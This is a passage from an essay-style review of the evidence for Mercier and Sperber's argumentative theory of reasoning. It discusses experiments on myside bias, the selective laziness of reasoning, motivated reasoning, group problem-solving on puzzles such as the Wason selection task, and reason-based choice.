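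Her case could, however, count against the claim that solitary reasoning pulls people towards what is easy to justify. In many families, a woman has to explain a decision not to have children, but not a decision to have them. If she expected to answer to such a family, her reasoning should have pulled her towards having children. If she instead reasoned her way to not having them, against her earlier intentions, the planner view would explain her choice better than the argumentative theory. But if she mainly cared what other musicians thought, and the choice seemed natural to them, both views would predict it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to ask her, before she began to deliberate, what she intended to do and whose approval she wanted.

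## Whether the bias appears where the theory predicts

According to the argumentative theory, people are lenient with the reasons they produce and strict but fair with the reasons they hear. The most direct test is to have people judge the same argument both as their own and as someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) did this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by misleading participants about who had written which argument.

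Their method relies on *choice blindness*, people's tendency not to notice when an experimenter secretly changes one of their answers. In an earlier choice-blindness study, participants said how much they agreed with moral statements, and the experimenters reversed some of the answers by sleight of hand. Many participants missed the switch and then defended the opposite of what they had said.

Trouche and colleagues recruited 237 people in the United States online and gave each of them five short logic problems. For each, a participant chose one of five answers and explained her choice. She then saw the problems again, along with answers and explanations that supposedly came from other participants, and could change her answer. On one problem, the experimenters falsely told her that she had given a different answer, and presented her real answer and explanation as someone else's.

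About half the participants later said they had noticed the change, and the main analysis leaves them out. A second experiment, with 174 people, used the same trick.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the main analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 42 of 64 (66%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 18 of 44 (41%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |

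In the second experiment, participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Of the 86 in the main analysis, 67 kept their first answer. They abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (24 and 20 per cent), so writing an argument didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They were better at judging their own argument when they thought a stranger had written it.

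Discover magazine's article, also called *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, points out that the people who noticed the trick had tended to do well on the problems. The others may not have been paying much attention, but inattention would not explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

A more serious problem is that the trick changed several things at once. A participant came to believe both that someone else had written her argument and that she had given a different answer, so the argument now seemed to be against her. Trouche and colleagues accept that this disagreement may be what matters, and that people may be lenient with anyone's argument for a conclusion they share. A participant who had been wrong also saw the right answer on the screen, labelled as her own, and may have recognised it as right without finding any fault in her old argument. An experimenter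 could check this by showing people the other answer while telling them truthfully which argument was theirs.

### Reasons for and against an answer

If people already look for support for their answers, asking them for a supporting reason should change nothing, while asking for an opposing one should make them less sure. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested this with general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. People are usually overconfident in this task. In earlier studies, when people said an answer had a 90 per cent chance of being right, they were correct only about 75 per cent of the time.

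In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way, then ten more after listing every reason they could find for and against each answer. In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each. Overconfidence here is the average stated probability minus the percentage of right answers.

| What participants wrote | Overconfidence without writing reasons | Overconfidence when writing reasons |
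|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One supporting reason | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One opposing reason | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Asking people for a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because they were already thinking of one. People had trouble finding opposing reasons. Of the 66 asked for them, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers excluded those 11 from the main analysis.

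Mercier and Sperber overstate the result when they write that people who had to think of opposing reasons were "much less overconfident". Overconfidence fell from 7.4 to 5.2 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The reliable improvement was in *calibration*, which measures how closely the probabilities people state match how often they are right. Writing one supporting and one opposing reason produced no reliable improvement. Koriat and colleagues noticed that in this group the opposing reason often just qualified the supporting one.

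The experiment shows that people neglect evidence against an answer they have chosen, but it doesn't show that they do so because they expect to argue. Mercier and Sperber suggest that participants treated their answers as opinions that somebody might challenge. A simpler explanation is that people choose whichever answer they have found more reasons for, so when they are asked how sure they are, most of the reasons they have in mind support that answer.

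Another finding fits the theory less well. Mercier and Sperber predict a bias towards one's own claims, not towards confirmation in general. But when participants listed reasons for and against both answers, they gave an average of 18.3 reasons for an answer and 13.4 against one, counting both the answers they chose and those they rejected. This looks like a general preference for positive evidence. Koriat and colleagues caution that asking for the correct answer may have encouraged this preference, since people asked to pick the incorrect one might have looked for reasons against.

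### Wanting a rule to be false

People can find counterexamples when they want to. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), Dawson, Gilovich and Regan gave students a reason to hope that the rule in Wason's four-card puzzle was false.

In their first study, 44 Cornell University students filled in a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and were told whether they counted as high or low on this trait. They then had to test a claim about a group of monks and rabbis, using four cards that each stood for one of the men. Some students were given the claim that all the men low on the trait had died early, and others the claim that all the men high on it had. Of the students whose own type the claim linked with early death, 46 per cent chose the right two cards, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

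The second study used stereotypes that the students suggested, such as "all women are bad drivers." A student testing this stereotype should check the woman and the good driver, since only a woman who drives well would refute it.

| Stereotype in the rule | Students in the group who solved the task | Other students who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 52% of 31 | 16% of 25 |
| Positive | 14% of 14 | 20% of 10 |

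Almost everyone in both studies picked the first of these cards. The threatened students did better because they also picked the second, which people usually overlook. Knowing the stereotype well doesn't explain their success, because students did no better than others when the stereotype about their own group was flattering.

Mercier and Sperber argue from this study that myside bias does not come from limited working memory. That seems right, because the puzzle is logically the same whether or not the rule is insulting. They find the same pattern in tasks where people have to discover a rule. Fewer than one in ten people manage to test their own hypothesis by trying to refute it, even when told to, but more do when the hypothesis seems to be someone else's.

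These studies give less support to the claim that people judge other people's ideas more strictly than their own. In the first study, every student was testing someone else's hypothesis, and the students it didn't threaten tested it badly. In the second, it made no difference whether a student had suggested the stereotype herself or heard it from another student. A student who mentions a stereotype may not believe it, but together with the selective laziness experiment, these results suggest that people become careful when they dislike or reject a conclusion, whoever it comes from.

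Dawson and colleagues explain their results without mentioning persuasion. They suggest that people ask whether they *can* believe a claim they like, so a little supporting evidence is enough, but ask whether they *must* believe a claim they dislike, and look for reasons to reject it. The samples were small, and a later study with a similar task, *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along*, had less clear-cut results. It asked people to test pundits' claims about the 2012 American presidential election. Participants' answers depended on a combination of their politics, which candidate the claim favoured and whether they took the test before or after the vote.

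### Judging unwelcome evidence

People who judge other people's arguments strictly may still judge them unfairly. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to assess two studies of whether it deters crime. One study found that it does and the other that it doesn't, though their methods were almost identical. Participants consistently judged the study that contradicted their view to be much worse conducted. Afterwards their views were more extreme, an effect called *attitude polarization*.

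Later researchers found similar results. Kari Edwards and Edward Smith reported in 1996 that people often spend longer on arguments whose conclusions they reject, and use most of that time to look for counterarguments. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found in 2006 that political arguments most readily polarize the best-informed people, who can think of more objections.

This seems to count against the prediction that people evaluate arguments fairly. Mercier and Sperber reply that participants were mostly producing their own arguments, which the theory predicts will be biased. Edwards and Smith's findings on how people spend the extra time support this description.

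In Mercier's later two-step account, people first judge an argument fairly and then, if it is too weak to persuade them, look for objections. Suppose Martin texts Sarah an argument for the flat in Brooklyn and then his phone dies. Sarah thinks of three objections, gets no reply, and becomes more attached to Soho. If they had been talking, Martin might have answered all three.

Mercier used this account to explain why arguments sometimes backfire, making people more certain of the opposite. Backfiring may be less common than it seemed when he wrote. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections of political claims on dozens of issues, and the corrections hardly ever backfired.

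A study that records only the final verdict can't separate the two steps. Mercier says it's an open question whether what people believe or whom they trust already biases the first step. So the experiments on unwelcome evidence neither refute nor support the prediction of fair evaluation.

Making it hard for people to produce objections should allow a better test. Mercier and Sperber describe a similar experiment on moral hypocrisy by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno. Participants could give themselves a short, enjoyable task and leave a long, hard one to someone else, or let a computer decide at random. Those who took the easy task rated their choice as fairer than the people left with the hard task did. The difference disappeared when participants had to do another mental task while making these ratings, apparently because they needed time to think of excuses.

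An experimenter could ask people to judge unwelcome studies under the same distracting conditions. If the bias comes from producing objections, distraction should reduce it, but if the first judgement is already biased, the bias should remain. The experiment would need both good and bad studies, because distracted people might rate them all alike simply because they couldn't follow them.

Varying the quality of the studies would help show whether people are strict but fair. Someone who is should be harder on unwelcome studies in general and especially hard on the bad ones, as people were with their own wrong answers in the selective laziness experiment. Lord and colleagues could not have seen this pattern because the two studies they used were about equally good.

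Some evidence suggests that people evaluate conclusive arguments fairly. Mercier reports that when people get a simple mathematical puzzle wrong and then hear an argument for the right answer, they are equally likely to change their minds whether or not they were very confident. But a short proof is much harder to object to than a study of the death penalty, so people may judge arguments fairly only when they cannot easily avoid the conclusion.

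### Arguing for an assigned side

In all these experiments, people had their own views or hopes. A researcher can test whether the need to persuade causes the bias by assigning people a side instead.

Christopher Wolfe and Anne Britt asked people to write essays for or against an unpopular proposal, using online texts. In a commentary on Mercier and Sperber, Wolfe explains that the writers often left out the other side's case, and did so just as much when they personally disagreed with the side they had to defend. This supports the argumentative theory, since the writers' own opinions could not have caused the omissions. The writers had looked up texts from both sides, so the bias entered when they chose what to write, not when they gathered information.

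Wolfe doesn't think the results support the theory. He and his colleagues found that readers agreed more with essays that presented the other side's points and rebutted them, and thought better of the people who wrote them. If myside bias exists because it helps people persuade, it is odd that it makes their essays less persuasive. Mercier and Sperber could answer that in conversation the other person raises the objections, so a speaker needn't anticipate them, and that writing is too recent to have shaped the bias. That plausibly explains why writers leave out objections, but it doesn't explain another of Wolfe's findings, that tutorials on argument significantly reduce the bias. Mercier and Sperber had said it would count against their theory if people could easily set the bias aside, so whether this finding does depends on how much teaching one regards as easy.

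Arguing for a side can also change what people believe. In a 2022 study of international debating competitions, Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele found that debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had been randomly assigned to defend. The shift persisted after the debate, even though the debaters had by then heard the opposing arguments. If they had weighed those arguments fairly, their beliefs should have moved back towards the middle, although debaters may spend most of the debate preparing rebuttals.

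David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger found in 2020 that giving people an incentive to argue for someone was enough to change their beliefs about matters such as guilt and punishment. This happened even among professional lawyers, who learn to keep their own judgement separate from their client's case, and even when people were paid for forming true beliefs.

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers explain this by proposing that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A person who believes what she says doesn't have to hide anything, so she is less likely to give herself away. If they are right, a debater should come to believe in her side because believing makes her more convincing.

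In Mercier and Sperber's theory, a speaker only has to search for reasons on one side, and she needn't believe the conclusion they support. Mercier and Sperber say that people prepare reasons to meet other people's challenges, not to convince themselves. Her belief might still shift as a side effect, because after preparing her case she remembers mostly reasons that favour it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could check whether debaters who have come to believe in their side are more persuasive than equally well-prepared debaters who haven't. Von Hippel and Trivers should expect the believers to be more persuasive, while Mercier and Sperber's theory doesn't require belief to make a difference.

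The studies of assigned sides are the best evidence that the need to persuade can produce the bias. They fit older findings that Mercier and Sperber cite. Thinking about an opinion makes it more extreme, especially when a person has already committed herself to it, and having to justify a decision makes people defend it more strongly. These studies can't show that the need to persuade causes the bias when nobody has asked for an argument.

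### Other explanations of the bias

Some apparently biased judgements may be rational. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that the death penalty does not deter murder. She thinks that half of all studies are sound, and that a sound study gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time. She thinks the other half are no more accurate than a coin toss.

She now reads a study that finds a deterrent effect. By the rules of probability, she should put the chance that it is sound at only 26 per cent, whereas she should have put it at 62 per cent if the study had found no effect. She is right to be more suspicious of the first result, just as anyone would be right to doubt kitchen scales that gave an apple's weight as two kilos. So the ratings in Lord's experiment don't by themselves show that people were reasoning badly.

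Polarization is harder to justify in this way. The study that found an effect should still raise her belief in deterrence, from 10 to about 21 per cent. If she then reads a study with the opposite result, she should return to 10 per cent. She shouldn't end up more certain than she began. More complicated models can produce that outcome, for example if she also has beliefs about whether the researchers are honest. But prior beliefs can't explain the debaters, who learned nothing about the topic from finding out which side they were on.

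People may also reason in a biased way to protect a good opinion of themselves or to avoid frightening news. In experiments by Peter Ditto and colleagues, participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for an enzyme deficiency. Some learned that the test often gave false alarms. Those with a worrying result used this information to question the test, while those with a reassuring result discounted the information.

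Anyone planning for her own long-term interests should want to know whether she is ill, so this result is hard to explain on the planner view. It doesn't obviously fit the argumentative theory either. Mercier and Sperber think that participants were preparing to defend their belief that they were healthy, but it isn't clear who would have challenged it. Fear is a simpler explanation. But comfort alone doesn't help anyone survive, so someone who explains the bias as protection against fear still has to say why natural selection would have allowed it. Mercier and Sperber can also point out that participants looked for a reason to doubt the test, whereas wishful thinkers might have just ignored it.

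The philosopher Uwe Peters (2020) suggests a different social benefit, which is that biased beliefs about people can help make themselves true. A father convinced that his daughter is musical notices every sign of talent and keeps encouraging her, and she may become a good musician as a result. This could benefit the father even if he never argues with anyone about her talent. It is a reasonable explanation of some biased beliefs about people and groups, but it does not apply to beliefs about the past, such as the belief that the Sabines were Roman, because holding them cannot make them true.

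Kahan (2013) thinks that biased political reasoning helps people form and keep beliefs that show loyalty to groups they care about. He found that it was most common in people who scored highest on cognitive reflection, a measure of how readily people check their first answer. If the bias came from a failure to think carefully, these people should have shown it least. This fits the idea that careful thinkers are better at finding reasons for what their group believes. But they would also be better at finding reasons to persuade opponents, so the finding doesn't show whether the bias serves loyalty or argument.

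Stanovich (2013) reviews evidence from many kinds of task that myside bias has little to do with intelligence. In one task, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and those with greater cognitive ability were no less one-sided. Kahan, however, found more bias in the most reflective people. The two measured different things, and political questions may give people more reason to defend a side.

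Neither result suggests that people are biased because they can't reason better. The argumentative theory can explain this easily, since an able speaker has as much reason to favour her own case as anyone else. Stanovich's explanation, that some beliefs resist contrary ideas better than others, is harder to apply to the debaters, because they had only just learned which side they must defend.

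## Whether people reason better together than alone

Someone who looks mainly for reasons to support her own ideas will miss their faults, but the people she argues with may find them. If reasoning evolved for argument, people who fail a puzzle alone should often solve it together. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Wason's selection task, in which participants decide which of four cards could break a rule.

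In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the Wason selection task to 143 undergraduates, 32 working alone and 111 in 20 groups of five or six. Some groups began with a discussion, while in others the members first tried the task individually. Three of the 32 individuals (9 per cent) chose the right two cards, compared with 15 of the 20 groups (75 per cent). Mercier and Sperber round these figures to about 10 and 80 per cent. Moshman and Geil concluded that groups succeeded by reasoning together, not by imitating one member or giving in to pressure, and reported that groups typically built better arguments than individuals did.

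### What a single solver can explain

A group could succeed because one member already has the answer and explains it. Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group adopts the right answer as long as at least one member has found it. If a proportion *p* of people can solve a puzzle alone, the chance that a random group of *n* people includes a solver is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10 per cent and groups have five members, that chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. For groups of five to succeed 80 per cent of the time in this way, about 27.5 per cent of people would have to be able to solve the puzzle alone.

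| Individuals who solve it alone | Groups of five with a solver | Groups of six with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 38% | 43% |
| 10% | 41% | 47% |
| 20% | 67% | 74% |
| 27.5% | 80% | 85% |

If 9 per cent of Moshman and Geil's students could have solved the task alone, about eight of the 20 groups should have included a solver. Since 15 groups succeeded, about seven must have found an answer that none of their members would have found alone. This is possible because different members can supply different parts of the solution. One may realise that nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule, and another may ask what a vowel behind the 7 would mean.

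But chance could explain much of the gap, since three solvers are very few to generalise from. If the true proportion of solvers had been 20 per cent, a sample of 32 would have included three or fewer about one time in eleven. Truth wins would then predict about 14 successful groups, which is close to the number observed. Groups may also have tried harder or spent longer on the task than individuals.

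Researchers can avoid this guesswork by recording everyone's answer before the discussion, as Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) did in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They gave students at the University of Neuchâtel this puzzle: Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they cannot tell, but the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

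The main analysis covered 87 students in 22 groups. An answer counted as right only if the student could justify it. Nineteen students (22 per cent) were right before the discussion. Eleven groups included at least one of them, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of those groups, a single student convinced others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three of the other 11 groups also found the right answer, so 14 of the 22 groups succeeded.

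The formula would also have predicted 14 successes, because about 14 groups would include a solver if solvers were spread randomly, as it assumes. Only 11 groups did. A researcher who knew only the totals would have concluded that truth wins explained every success, when three groups had reached a solution that none of their members had at the start.

The students seem to have understood the solution as well. When they worked alone again, 39 per cent solved two new problems. The right answer to one of these was "cannot be determined", so they couldn't have solved both by repeating "yes".

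### The best argument or the most confident speaker

Groups might settle on the right answer only because people who are right sound sure of themselves. In a 1997 experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong.

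Trouche and colleagues removed the effect of the speaker by printing arguments that earlier participants had given. Forty-two students in Paris answered three short puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem, and read one argument after each. Students who had answered wrongly and then read an argument for the right answer changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases, while those who had answered correctly and then read an argument for the usual wrong answer did so in none of 35.

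The researchers repeated the test online with the puzzle about Paul. Of the 166 people who had made the usual mistake, 65 (39 per cent) switched to the right answer after reading one argument, and 62 of them could then justify it. All 19 people who had been right kept their answer. Those who had been surest of the wrong answer were no less likely to give it up. The researchers also used the same argument with an altered puzzle, in which it no longer worked, and it misled only one of 26 people, so clever wording doesn't explain why people switched.

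More than half of these people remained unconvinced after reading a printed argument, whereas in Neuchâtel the solvers convinced every group. A reader who misunderstands a printed argument can't ask about it, but in a discussion the solver can find out what the others have missed and explain it differently.

Confidence mattered more for one arithmetic problem that the researchers gave to French ten-year-olds. It was a version of an old puzzle in which a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, as anyone can check by adding up what he pays and receives, but many people think he makes $10. When a group included a child who had solved the problem, the group adopted the right answer in only eight of 13 cases, compared with 14 of 15 on two other arithmetic problems. The children who got their version right had good reasons for their answer,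 but Trouche and colleagues suggest that they found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

Groups don't always adopt the right answer, even when a member could prove it. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis said that the person who is right needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the answer, and that the others must know enough to follow. For example, children who don't know the difference between a wheel's speed of rotation and the speed of a point on its rim may hear a correct explanation and still find the wrong one more sensible.

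### Seeing answers without hearing reasons

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested whether people do as well by only seeing one another's answers as by discussing them. In 12 classes, 226 first-year students worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle and the puzzle about Paul, writing down an answer about once a minute. They first worked alone. Then students in six classes could discuss their answers with their neighbours, while those in the other six could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak.

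The right answer spread through the classes that talked, but little or not at all through the silent ones. The classes had 19 students on average, and each student spoke only to those sitting nearby, so the answer could spread through a class only if people who had just accepted it passed it on. In further experiments, arguments didn't become less convincing as participants passed them from one person to the next. Telling people that a majority accepted the answer didn't help it spread, and attributing it to an authority helped very little.

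For these puzzles, then, people need the reasons as well as the answers, but face-to-face argument may not be the only way to get them. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion of the selection task with auctions between participants who had conflicting incentives. The participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups do, and they could apply what they had learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu credit the pooling of information and the feedback that participants got from their payoffs. The auctions show that people can discover the solution together without trying to persuade one another. They don't show that pooling information is enough on its own, because participants also had feedback that discussion groups don't get.

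### Japan and Guatemala

Most of this research took place in Western universities, where teachers tend to encourage debate. If people elsewhere gained nothing from discussion, the ability to benefit from arguments might come from Western schooling.

In *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan* (2018), Boku, Yama and Mercier had participants work on a logical problem alone, then in small groups, then alone on a new form of it, and once more after a delay. Every group in which someone had already solved the problem agreed on the right answer. Most of the other groups found it too, which is better than Western groups usually do. Participants kept what they had learned when they later worked alone.

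Japanese participants in an earlier experiment were more reluctant to disagree openly. They estimated the weights of animals, first alone, then with a partner and then alone again. Discussion improved only the final private estimates. Some people had apparently accepted a partner's figure for the sake of harmony, even though they knew it wasn't an improvement.

In *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*, Castelain, Girotto and colleagues (2016) found that indigenous Maya in Guatemala also reasoned better in groups. They showed myside bias when reasoning alone. Arguments for the right answer convinced them more often than arguments for a wrong one.

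These studies make it unlikely that only people with a Western education benefit from argument. They don't show that the ability is an adaptation, because people everywhere talk and disagree, and children could learn from that to judge reasons. Mercier took part in all of these studies, so it would be useful for researchers with no stake in his theory to repeat them.

### When nobody can prove the answer

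Many of the questions people discuss have no answer that one person can prove to the others. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, gave 1,958 people in large groups a logical or mathematical problem, a factual question or an ethical one. Discussion improved individuals' answers to the logical and factual questions. The researchers also combined each group's answers into one, which was better after discussion for logical problems and better or about the same for factual questions. That is reassuring, because discussion may lead people to share a mistake, and combining their answers would then no longer cancel it out.

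Discussion can also help people make numerical estimates. The psychologist Tom Stafford describes an experiment with the audience at a live event in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*. The analysis covered 1,400 people in 280 groups of five, who gave their own estimates and then agreed on a group estimate after a minute's discussion. The average of four group estimates was more accurate than the average of all 1,400 individual estimates.

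In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Stafford describes a later study of Fermi estimation, which means breaking a quantity into parts that are easier to guess. To estimate the number of piano tuners in a city, for example, someone might guess how many pianos there are and how many one tuner can service in a year. Groups told to use this method became somewhat more accurate. People who used it alone improved less, even when the researchers averaged their estimates. Group members may have improved one another's breakdown of the problem or corrected one another's guesses.

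When people make estimates, confidence may be a useful guide. Groups gain more from discussion if the members who know more are also more confident. If the confident members are wrong, nobody can easily prove it, and groups judging whether factual statements are true can become less accurate by agreeing on a mistake.

Groups don't always pool what their members know, even when doing so would help them decide better. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose among candidates for student president. Taken together, the facts the members had favoured one candidate, but the experimenters had divided them up so that each member's share favoured another. Most groups talked mainly about the facts they all had in common and chose the worse candidate.

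Discussion can do more harm when people already agree. *Group polarization* is the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after a discussion. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty Colorado residents, some from liberal Boulder and others from conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in the opinions they recorded privately.

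Mercier and Sperber attribute group polarization to the exchange of one-sided reasons. But group members may also want to seem at least as committed as everyone else. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review found evidence for both explanations, though exchanging arguments had the larger effect.

Disagreement can have the opposite effect. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues invited 523 American voters with varied political views to spend a weekend discussing national issues. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. The voters also read balanced briefing material and had trained moderators, so disagreement may not be the only cause. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* says that discussion helps most when people share incentives but disagree about something. Most of the successful experiments meet those conditions,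 but much of politics does not.

### What people can do alone

The psychologist Wim De Neys argued in his commentary on Mercier and Sperber's 2011 article that people who fail these puzzles alone may reason better than their answers suggest. He and his colleagues compare puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer with versions that don't. In one puzzle, participants read that Jo was picked at random from a sample of 995 women and five men, and that Jo is finishing a degree in engineering and likes beer and loud music. Most participants say that Jo is probably a man, but they take longer to answer than when the description and the numbers favor the same answer.

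The bat-and-ball puzzle gives a similar result. In its easy version, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2, so the banana must cost 90 cents. People who get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong are less sure of that answer than of their answer to the easy version. De Neys concludes that they sense a conflict between their answer and the logic of the problem, even though nobody has argued with them.

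But people who sense a conflict often keep their answer anyway. In the same research, participants who thought the ball cost 10 cents were still more than 80 per cent confident. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick's *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023) reports 59 studies with more than 72,000 participants, mostly on this puzzle. Participants often kept the wrong answer when encouraged to think further, and many kept it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it. This fits the claim that people thinking alone are too easily satisfied, but it also means that hearing a good reason doesn't always correct them.

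Bence Bago and De Neys asked when people who solve such puzzles find the answer. Participants first answer under a tight deadline while keeping a pattern in memory, which leaves them little chance to deliberate. They then answer again with as much time as they like. *The smart System 1* (2019) reports seven studies of the bat-and-ball puzzle in which many of the people who were right in the end had been right the first time. If deliberation normally corrected intuition, most of them should have started out wrong.

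This weakens the idea that reasoning exists mainly to check intuition, an idea that Mercier and Sperber criticise. Bago and De Neys also found that people who answered correctly at once often couldn't explain why until they had time to deliberate. This finding fits Mercier and Sperber's theory even better, because deliberation helped these people justify a conclusion they had already reached.

But these participants were alone, so the results don't show that people need others to get things right. Mercier and Sperber can say that quick right answers come from intuition, and that their theory is about reasoning. Supporters of the planner view can't claim such answers as successes for slow, multi-step planning either. Quick answers may also depend on what people have learned before. Esther Boissin and colleagues found in 2021 that after a short explanation of the bat-and-ball puzzle, many people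 who had got it wrong could solve similar puzzles, often in their first rapid answer.

The best evidence that solitary deliberation helps comes from people who correct their own wrong answers, as some of Bago and De Neys's participants did. Students in the classes that Claidière and colleagues studied also improved on the bat-and-ball puzzle while working alone. In the classes that later had no discussion, the odds of a right answer rose by about 40 per cent from one measurement to the next. People can therefore correct themselves without help, but far more learned the answer from a discussion.

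### What the success of groups says about function

Groups would probably outperform individuals whatever reasoning evolved for. Their members know different things and make different mistakes, and checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. If reasoning had evolved for planning hunts, hunters would still have done better by comparing their plans. The 75 per cent success rate of Moshman and Geil's groups therefore gives little reason by itself to prefer the argumentative theory.

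The theory does at least predict a large benefit from discussion, which most people, including specialists, underestimate. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found this in six studies that asked participants to solve the selection task and estimate how well individuals and groups do on it. But Mercier and Sperber already knew of Moshman and Geil's result when they published their theory, so that result can't count as a successful prediction. The studies in Japan and Guatemala are better tests in this respect because they came after the theory.

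How people respond to arguments is more informative than how often groups succeed. In the printed-argument experiments, people who had been wrong often changed their minds, and people who had been right almost never did. The theory requires listeners who respond this way, but people could also have this ability if reasoning had evolved to help individuals plan. Someone who can't solve a crossword clue may see at once that a friend's answer is right, but this doesn't show that her ability to recognize the answer evolved for learning from others.

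It is harder to explain on the planner view why people stop looking for mistakes so soon when they are alone. The participants had all the information they needed, and the correct argument was short enough for many of them to accept on first reading. But a participant loses nothing by getting a puzzle wrong, so she has little reason to keep checking. A planner might look harder for mistakes in a decision about her own life.

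Some philosophers take a position between the two views. They agree with the traditional view that reasoning evolved to improve people's knowledge and decisions, but they think it evolved to do this when people reason together. The success of groups fits this position at least as well as it fits the idea that speakers evolved to persuade. To test which is right, researchers could compare groups whose members all gain from a right answer with groups in which each member gains only if the others adopt her answer. If reasoning evolved for shared discovery, people should look for objections to their own answers more often in the first kind of group. If it evolved for persuasion, they should leave most of the objections to others in both kinds.

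It would also help to separate the reasons a group produces from the experience of arguing. An experimenter could record a successful discussion, then give someone working alone every reason the members mentioned and as much time as the group had. If she did as well as the group, groups would owe their success to having more reasons to consider. If she did worse, the difference would have to come from something in the exchange itself, such as being able to object and get an answer.

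## Whether deliberation improves a person's own choices

Someone who makes a bad choice for herself has to live with the result, unlike someone who fails a logic puzzle. If deliberation leads her to prefer the option she can most easily defend when another would serve her better, critics have a good case that reasoning is an unreliable way to plan.

*Reason-based choice* means choosing an option because reasons for it are easy to find and defend. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, proposed that people facing a hard decision often seek or construct reasons to settle the conflict and justify their choice to themselves and others. Choosing by reasons usually leads to the same option as choosing what one values most. For example, someone who values the taste of a loaf of bread can also cite that taste as a reason for buying it. To tell the two apart, researchers need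 a reason unrelated to how good the option is.

### The beer that was easy to defend

The attraction effect, in which an inferior extra option makes another one look better, supplies such a reason. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked 372 students to imagine shopping for beer. Beer A cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, while Beer B cost $2.80 and was rated 75. The right choice depends on how much the extra quality is worth to the student.

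Some students could also choose beer C, which cost $3.10 and had the same rating as B. C is a worse buy than B, and adding it doesn't help anyone judge whether B is worth 90 cents more than A. But it gives students who can't decide between A and B a reason to choose B, because B is clearly better than C. Other students saw beer D instead, which was as good as A but cost $2.20, so it made A easy to defend.

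Simonson promised some of the students complete confidentiality. He told the rest that a booklet would list their choices under their names, that the class would evaluate those choices and that they might have to justify them.

| Beers on offer | Chose B, confidential | Chose B, might have to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 64% | 73% |
| A, B and C (B is easy to defend) | 67% | 87% |
| A, B and D (A is easy to defend) | 57% | 53% |

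Replacing D with C raised B's share by 10 percentage points when choices were confidential and by 34 points when students might have to justify them. The students made a similar choice between cars. Across both products, Simonson's estimates imply that beating a third option multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 3.2 in the confidential group and by about 5 in the group that might have to justify its choices.

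An audience strengthened the effect but wasn't necessary for it. In the confidential group, the more economical car's share was 31 per cent when the third car made its rival easy to defend and 69 per cent when it made the economical car easy to defend. Simonson suggests that people who are unsure what they want use the comparison with the third car to decide between the other two, even in private.

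He also asked 21 graduate students to think aloud as they chose. One had rated the importance of a supermarket's distance 10 out of 10 and the variety of its goods 4. This student first picked the nearest of three supermarkets, then switched to the second nearest after noticing that it was closer and better stocked than the third. The third supermarket had no bearing on whether the student should travel farther for variety.

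These results don't show how much people lose. Someone who switches from A to B because of C may have been almost indifferent between A and B, and so be hardly worse off. The effect would do much harm only if it could change the choices of people who had a clear preference, or if many small losses added up.

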